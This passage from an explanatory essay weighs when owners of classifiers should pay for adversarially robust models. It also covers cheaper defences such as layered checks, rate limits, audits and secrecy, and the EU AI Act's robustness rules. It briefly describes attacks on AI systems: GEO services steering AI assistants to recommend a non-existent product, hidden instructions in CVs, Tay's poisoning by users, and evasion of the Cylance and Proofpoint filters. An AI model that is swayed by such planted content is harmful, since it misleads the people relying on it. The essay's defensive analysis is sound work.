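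People who confuse the two conclude that because somebody will attack a classifier, its owner must make the model itself harder to fool. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate wouldn't fix them. In the anaemia case, comparing patients' records with the clinical criteria exposed the problem. An insurer with a perfectly robust model would still have paid, because the model would have correctly read a record that was wrong.

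Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI search. In March 2026, Chinese national television showed how a generative engine optimization (GEO) service had got AI assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. Before the broadcast, half of the articles that the network of accounts they studied published on Bilibili had titles that promised a ranking. By September, only 18% did, though clients may have wanted something different. A filter trained to spot rankings would have missed more and more of the articles. But the accounts still published near-identical titles for the same clients at about the same time, so the researchers recommend checking how accounts behave as well as what each article says. Google extended its spam policies to cover manipulation of its AI answers by June. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports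 on research showing why Google will struggle to stop this manipulation at its source.

### The version that survives

The argument holds if "any" is removed and "valuable" is defined. When people would gain from a wrong decision, can influence what the classifier sees, and can keep trying without much effort, expense or risk, some of them will probably try to manipulate it in whatever way is easiest for them. The owner should check for these conditions and plan for manipulation before launch, then check again whenever somebody finds a new use for the decisions.

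The argument still covers many systems, including spam filters, benefit scores, search rankings and insurance claims. It leaves out the mole classifier as long as only the patient's own doctor relies on it. It also gives the designer no particular reason to expect a sophisticated attack, and no way to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

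## When protection is worth its cost, and which kind

A robust model is trained to keep its accuracy when people manipulate its inputs. Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need one. Some are unlikely to face an attack that a robust model would stop, and many others can protect themselves more cheaply by changing the system around the model. They support this with a simple calculation of when a robust model saves more than it costs.

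### Why robust models are expensive

The usual method of training a model to resist evasion is to look for a small change to each training example that would fool the model, then train the model to give the right answer for the changed version. Raff and colleagues estimate that this can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. A company that retrains its model every quarter would pay for that extra computing each time.

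Robust models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, because they rely less on clues that are informative but easy to fake. In the earlier spam example, a filter that spammers couldn't evade by adding the word "meeting" would have to give that word almost no weight, so it would block more legitimate messages about meetings.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, explain it with a classifier that adds up weighted features, as the bank's points system does. If an attacker can change each of n features by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that helps, the score moves by

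n × ε × average size of the weights.

Tiny changes hardly matter when a classifier has three features, but a photograph can have a million pixel values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker changes each value by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move it by only about 0.01, so a developer who tests a model with random noise may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

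The survey includes proofs that, for certain kinds of data, any accurate classifier must be vulnerable to small changes. These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. In one, every accurate neural network of a given size is vulnerable, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. The survey covers small changes to images, so it is a poor guide to a loan form with a dozen questions.

### The break-even point

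Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of A, and a share p of all its inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs the owner cn and a successful attack costs ca. Raff and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its average cost per decision is

cn(1 − p)(1 − A) + ca·p.

A robust model's accuracy is lower by z, so it is wrong about a share 1 − A + z of inputs. Their equation applies this error rate to attacks as well as to ordinary inputs, which gives an average cost of

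cn(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ca·p(1 − A + z).

Compared with the ordinary model, the robust one adds ordinary mistakes that cost cn(1 − p)z and prevents attacks that would have cost ca·p(A − z). It is worth having if it prevents more than it adds, which means that

z < ca·p·A ÷ (cn(1 − p) + ca·p).

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of which are attacks, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. An ordinary model that is 95% accurate on the non-attack cases gets 495 of them wrong and lets through all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. To do at least as well, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate across all 10,000 decisions, which is about one percentage point below the ordinary model's 95%.

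Raff and colleagues accept that equal costs are unrealistic. When a lender approves an honest borrower by mistake, the borrower may still repay, or a court may recover some of the loan, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose about 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting in other cases.

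| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

The 48-point figure doesn't justify using a model that loses 48 points of accuracy, because that model would be right only 47% of the time. For a yes-or-no decision, tossing a coin would be right half the time, and no attacker could fool it. When attacks cost the owner this much, the coin would also beat the ordinary model, so the owner probably shouldn't let either model decide alone.

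The formula also leaves out the cost of training. Suppose a mistake and an attack each cost $10, attacks are 1% of inputs, and a robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy. The robust model saves 4.5 cents per decision. If it costs an extra $1 million to train, the company recovers that money only if the model makes more than 22 million decisions before it needs retraining.

### Which attacks are realistic

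Raff and colleagues rated evasion, poisoning and inversion attacks by how much the attacker knows. Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. Inversion means using a model's answers to copy it or to extract private information from its training data.

| Attack | Attacker can only submit inputs and see answers | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
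| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones require information that would take the attacker too many resources to get. "Solvable" attacks can be handled well by another technique, such as adding a little randomness to the model's answers so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. An average company has reason to consider a robust model only for "realistic" attacks, and even then Raff and colleagues would try other defences first.

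The ratings depend partly on their own judgement, and one of their case studies doesn't fit them well. Cylance, an antivirus company, sold its product to home users, so anyone could take it apart. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text the product associated with harmless programs, and adding that text to malicious files made the product accept them. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers used the same trick, but the Cylance attackers had full access to the detector, which the table lists as impractical. Raff and colleagues considered robust training one of the few workable remedies.

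They therefore make exceptions to their general advice. A company has more reason to want a robust model if it must give users the model, or if an intruder has already stolen the model's details. They also make exceptions for firms whose models other companies build into their own products, for banks, because a successful attack pays well, and for governments, because other governments' hackers may target them.

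### Attackers respond to the defence

The calculation treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers decide whether to attack partly by how easy and profitable it is. Suppose the robust model is 92% accurate and all errors are equally harmful. When 1% of inputs are attacks, the ordinary model makes 595 errors in 10,000 decisions and the robust one makes 800, so the owner chooses the ordinary model. Then somebody posts instructions for fooling it, and attacks rise to 10% of inputs. The ordinary model now makes 1,450 errors, while the robust one would make 800. If the owner had chosen the robust model, many of the extra attacks might never have happened, because most would have failed.

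The current share of attacks is therefore not enough to decide whether a classifier needs protection. Attacks may be rare because nobody has learned how to fool a new classifier yet, or because attackers have given up on a well-protected one. Colombia's poverty scores, for example, showed no clear sign of manipulation the year before the drop at the cutoff appeared.

A designer can instead work out what share of gamed inputs would change the decision. For a robust model that loses three points of accuracy, the break-even share is about 3.2% if all errors are equally harmful, and about 0.03% if a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as other errors. A share of 3.2% is high but possible, since companies' estimates of hidden text in CVs ranged from 1% to 10%. One moderately popular trick could push the share above 0.03%.

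Raff and colleagues partly accept this point. They expect that as a company improves its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option, so they recommend including robustness in long-term plans. They also assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, which makes robustness look more useful than it is, because attackers who don't know the model well often fail. The formula is better for identifying which assumptions matter than for making the final decision.

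### Features that are costly to fake

An owner can also discourage manipulation without making the model robust. One way is to rely on features that people can't change without giving up what they want, such as the link in a spammer's advertisement. Another is to use features that take years to build up, such as how long a borrower has had credit.

Both work only if people have to change what a feature is meant to measure, and the Colombian clerks didn't have to. Features can also become easier to fake, as tailored cover letters did once language models could write them. Honest people may also lack the features that are hard to fake. For example, a reliable borrower who has just moved to the country may have no credit history there.

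### Facebook's four layers

In most research on spam, one classifier reads a message and either blocks it or lets it through. But Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, report that a spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, the last of which is the classifier that examines the content.

| Layer | What it checks | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
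| Automation | Whether a program is acting instead of a person | Scripts and bots |
| Access | Whether the account got its permissions legitimately | Fake or stolen accounts |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an abusive one | Spam, fake engagement and mass copying of data |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech and terrorism |

The first three layers largely ignore the content of posts. The activity layer, for example, measures how fast an account acts, its mix of actions and how it interacts with other users. A spammer can reword an advertisement in seconds, but has to reach a lot of people to make money, and that is hard to do while behaving like an ordinary user.

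The layers can also share results. If the fake-account detector flags an account as suspicious but not definitely fake, Facebook can lower the amount of activity that triggers the activity layer. A separate system then chooses the response, which might be to ban the user, remove the post, show a test that is hard for bots, or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post at different times.

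If each of the four layers stopped half of all attacks, and their failures were independent, only one attack in 16 would get through. But their failures are probably related, since a spammer who pays real people to post from their own accounts would get past the first two layers at once. Honest users also have to pass every layer, so if each one wrongly stopped 1% of them, the four together would stop almost 4%. Apruzzese and colleagues explain how the system works but don't measure how much abuse each layer stops, so their account is better evidence of what attackers have to overcome than of how often attackers fail.

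### Limits on attempts

An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to learn it by trying inputs, so an owner can slow the search by limiting how many anyone may try. Lowd and Meek's quickest search needed about 3,000 test messages. If an email provider let each account send 100 messages a day, an attacker with one account would need a month, but an attacker with 30 accounts would need only a day.

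The limit is therefore only as strong as the obstacle to getting another account. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key, which sets a minimum effort for any attack. Owners can also reveal less in each answer. When a face-recognition company left its code and training data exposed online, Raff and colleagues recommended, among other things, that the service return only "match" or "no match". An exact score would show an attacker whether each small change had helped.

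These limits inconvenience honest users, who may not want to give a card number. They also don't stop a trick that works the first time. An applicant who hides text in a CV needs only one attempt per employer, and can learn the trick from somebody else.

### Random audits

A classifier's owner can investigate a random sample of its decisions, each thoroughly enough to find the right answer. Raff and colleagues recommend this for any classifier, whether or not its owner expects an attack, because it puts an upper bound on how common undetected attacks are likely to be.

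We can use the break-even shares to estimate how many audits that takes. For the robust model that loses three points, the share was 3.2% when all errors were equally harmful. If 3.2% of inputs were attacks, 94 random audits would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. Ninety-four clean audits would therefore be fairly good evidence that the owner doesn't currently need that model. But if an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share is 0.03%, and the owner would need about 9,200 clean audits to be equally confident.

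Audits can also discourage gaming by adding the risk of a penalty, which made it not worthwhile for the clinic to send another patient's photograph. But to catch a clinic that sent its most alarming genuine photograph of a mole, an auditor would have to examine the mole itself.

When manipulation leaves a pattern, as the repeated answers in Colombia did, searching for the pattern is more efficient than checking at random. Raff and colleagues suggest looking for unusual customer behaviour. If somebody who appears to live in France keeps asking a translation service to translate between languages other than French, the company might check whether they are trying to copy its model.

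### Retraining

Every attack takes time to prepare, and a change to the model can make that work useless. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining partly for this reason, although they consider quarterly retraining slow. As the spam example showed, success depends on whether the owner can change the filter faster than the attacker can find a new way past it.

Retraining does little if the trick doesn't depend on the details of the model. A clerk who can type in any answers will type in different ones. Retraining can also give attackers a new opportunity, because people who can influence a model's inputs may be able to influence what it learns. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned directly from Twitter users, and some of them soon taught it to write racist tweets. Raff and colleagues point out that a person could have reviewed the incoming data and approved each update, which would have cost little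 compared with the damage to Microsoft's reputation. But reviewing updates makes retraining slower.

### Leaving less to the classifier

Sometimes the best protection is not to use a classifier for the decision. The fraudsters in China who got past a tax office's face-recognition system obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing their invoices, rather than building a more robust face-recognition model. A fraudster would then have to steal or fraudulently obtain a key and could not get by with a stolen photograph.

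Where a classifier is still useful, its owner can limit what it decides alone. A lender might approve small loans automatically and send large ones to its staff. If attacks stayed at 1% of inputs but each cost 10 times as much as an ordinary mistake instead of 100 times, a robust model would be worth a loss of about nine points of accuracy instead of 48. There might also be fewer attacks, because each would bring in less. But a fraudster could take many small loans instead of one large one, so the lender would also need to limit the total.

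Human reviewers catch some things that software misses. Researchers designed a printed patch for a hat that stopped software from recognising the wearer's face. Raff and colleagues note that a person could crop the patch out of the picture, and that wearing it might attract more attention than an uncovered face. People are less reliable when the deception targets them too, as in the phishing study, where they missed many of the fake pages.

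### Should the rule be secret?

Spammers on Facebook waste effort because they don't know which layer stopped them. Hardt and colleagues observe that classifier owners often give gaming as their reason for secrecy, particularly in credit scoring. They argue that secrecy isn't a reliable solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They add that openness is desirable in itself and sometimes required by law.

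Colombia's formula leaked in a pamphlet, but a system's own output can also reveal how it works. A Proofpoint email filter added metadata to the messages it processed. Outsiders used the metadata to build a copy of the filter, on which they could test as many messages as they liked, and then got messages past the real one. Raff and colleagues still judged the risk to be low, because the attack did not affect the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system.

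Security researchers have long warned against "security by obscurity", meaning protection that fails once attackers learn how it works. But Apruzzese and colleagues point out that in practice attackers usually can't see the model and sometimes can't reach it. They add that no system is foolproof and that security measures exist to make attacks take more resources. Keeping the model secret does this, at least for a while.

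An owner can follow both pieces of advice by testing a classifier as if attackers knew everything about it, while keeping the details secret. Secrecy suits a spam filter, since few honest senders need to know how much weight it gives to the word "meeting". It is harder to justify for a lender, because people refused a loan have good reason to want to know why and what they could do about it. A lender could reasonably accept the 9% increase in error from the Kenyan experiment in exchange for letting applicants understand the rule, or find the increase too large if its profit margins are small. Hardt and colleagues hoped that better design would let some published classifiers do about as well as secret ones, but accepted that others might need secrecy.

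### Germany's published credit score

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has introduced a score from 100 to 999 points that uses twelve criteria, and calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has published how much each criterion matters and in which direction, so people can in principle work out their own scores. For example, a long credit history generally raises the score. Publishing that fact does little to help a fraudster, because nobody can quickly acquire a long history.

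SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about 25% of companies had switched from its older industry scores, and SCHUFA expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026. In September, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) covered an investigation that found SCHUFA was also using scores that consumers can't see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, but SCHUFA denies that it is less open than it claims.

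Legal pressure to disclose has also grown. ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) reported in October that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was considering how fully SCHUFA had been required to explain its calculations. Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa* that since 20 November the company has had to disclose what influences its score most.

The score has been open to consumers only since March 2026, so it is too early to tell whether people are gaming it. A borrower who raised their score without becoming more reliable might not default for years. If lenders also consult data that applicants can't see, a low rate of gaming would be weaker evidence that full disclosure is safe.

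### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions.

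The Act requires protection that suits the circumstances and the risks, and mentions measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data only "where appropriate". It doesn't require every high-risk system to use a robust model, so a provider could probably argue that audits or limits on attempts are enough for a particular system. The argument would be stronger if the provider had worked out who might attack and what an attack would cost.

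The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than many of the people who manipulate classifiers. Job applicants are allowed to submit CVs, although hiding instructions in them goes beyond what they were invited to do. The Colombian officials worked within the system they manipulated. Another part of the article could apply here, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. But it doesn't mention deliberate gaming.

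*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Bastounis and colleagues raise a mathematical objection. If greater stability sometimes requires lower accuracy, a law that demands both without giving numbers leaves providers to guess how much of each is enough. They argue that regulators who write such general requirements must account for the results on inevitable vulnerability.

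Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

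Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt from the rules unless their designs change significantly afterwards. A hiring filter that an employer introduces in November 2027 and never changes could remain exempt, even if applicants learn to fool it in 2028. But high-risk systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't changed.
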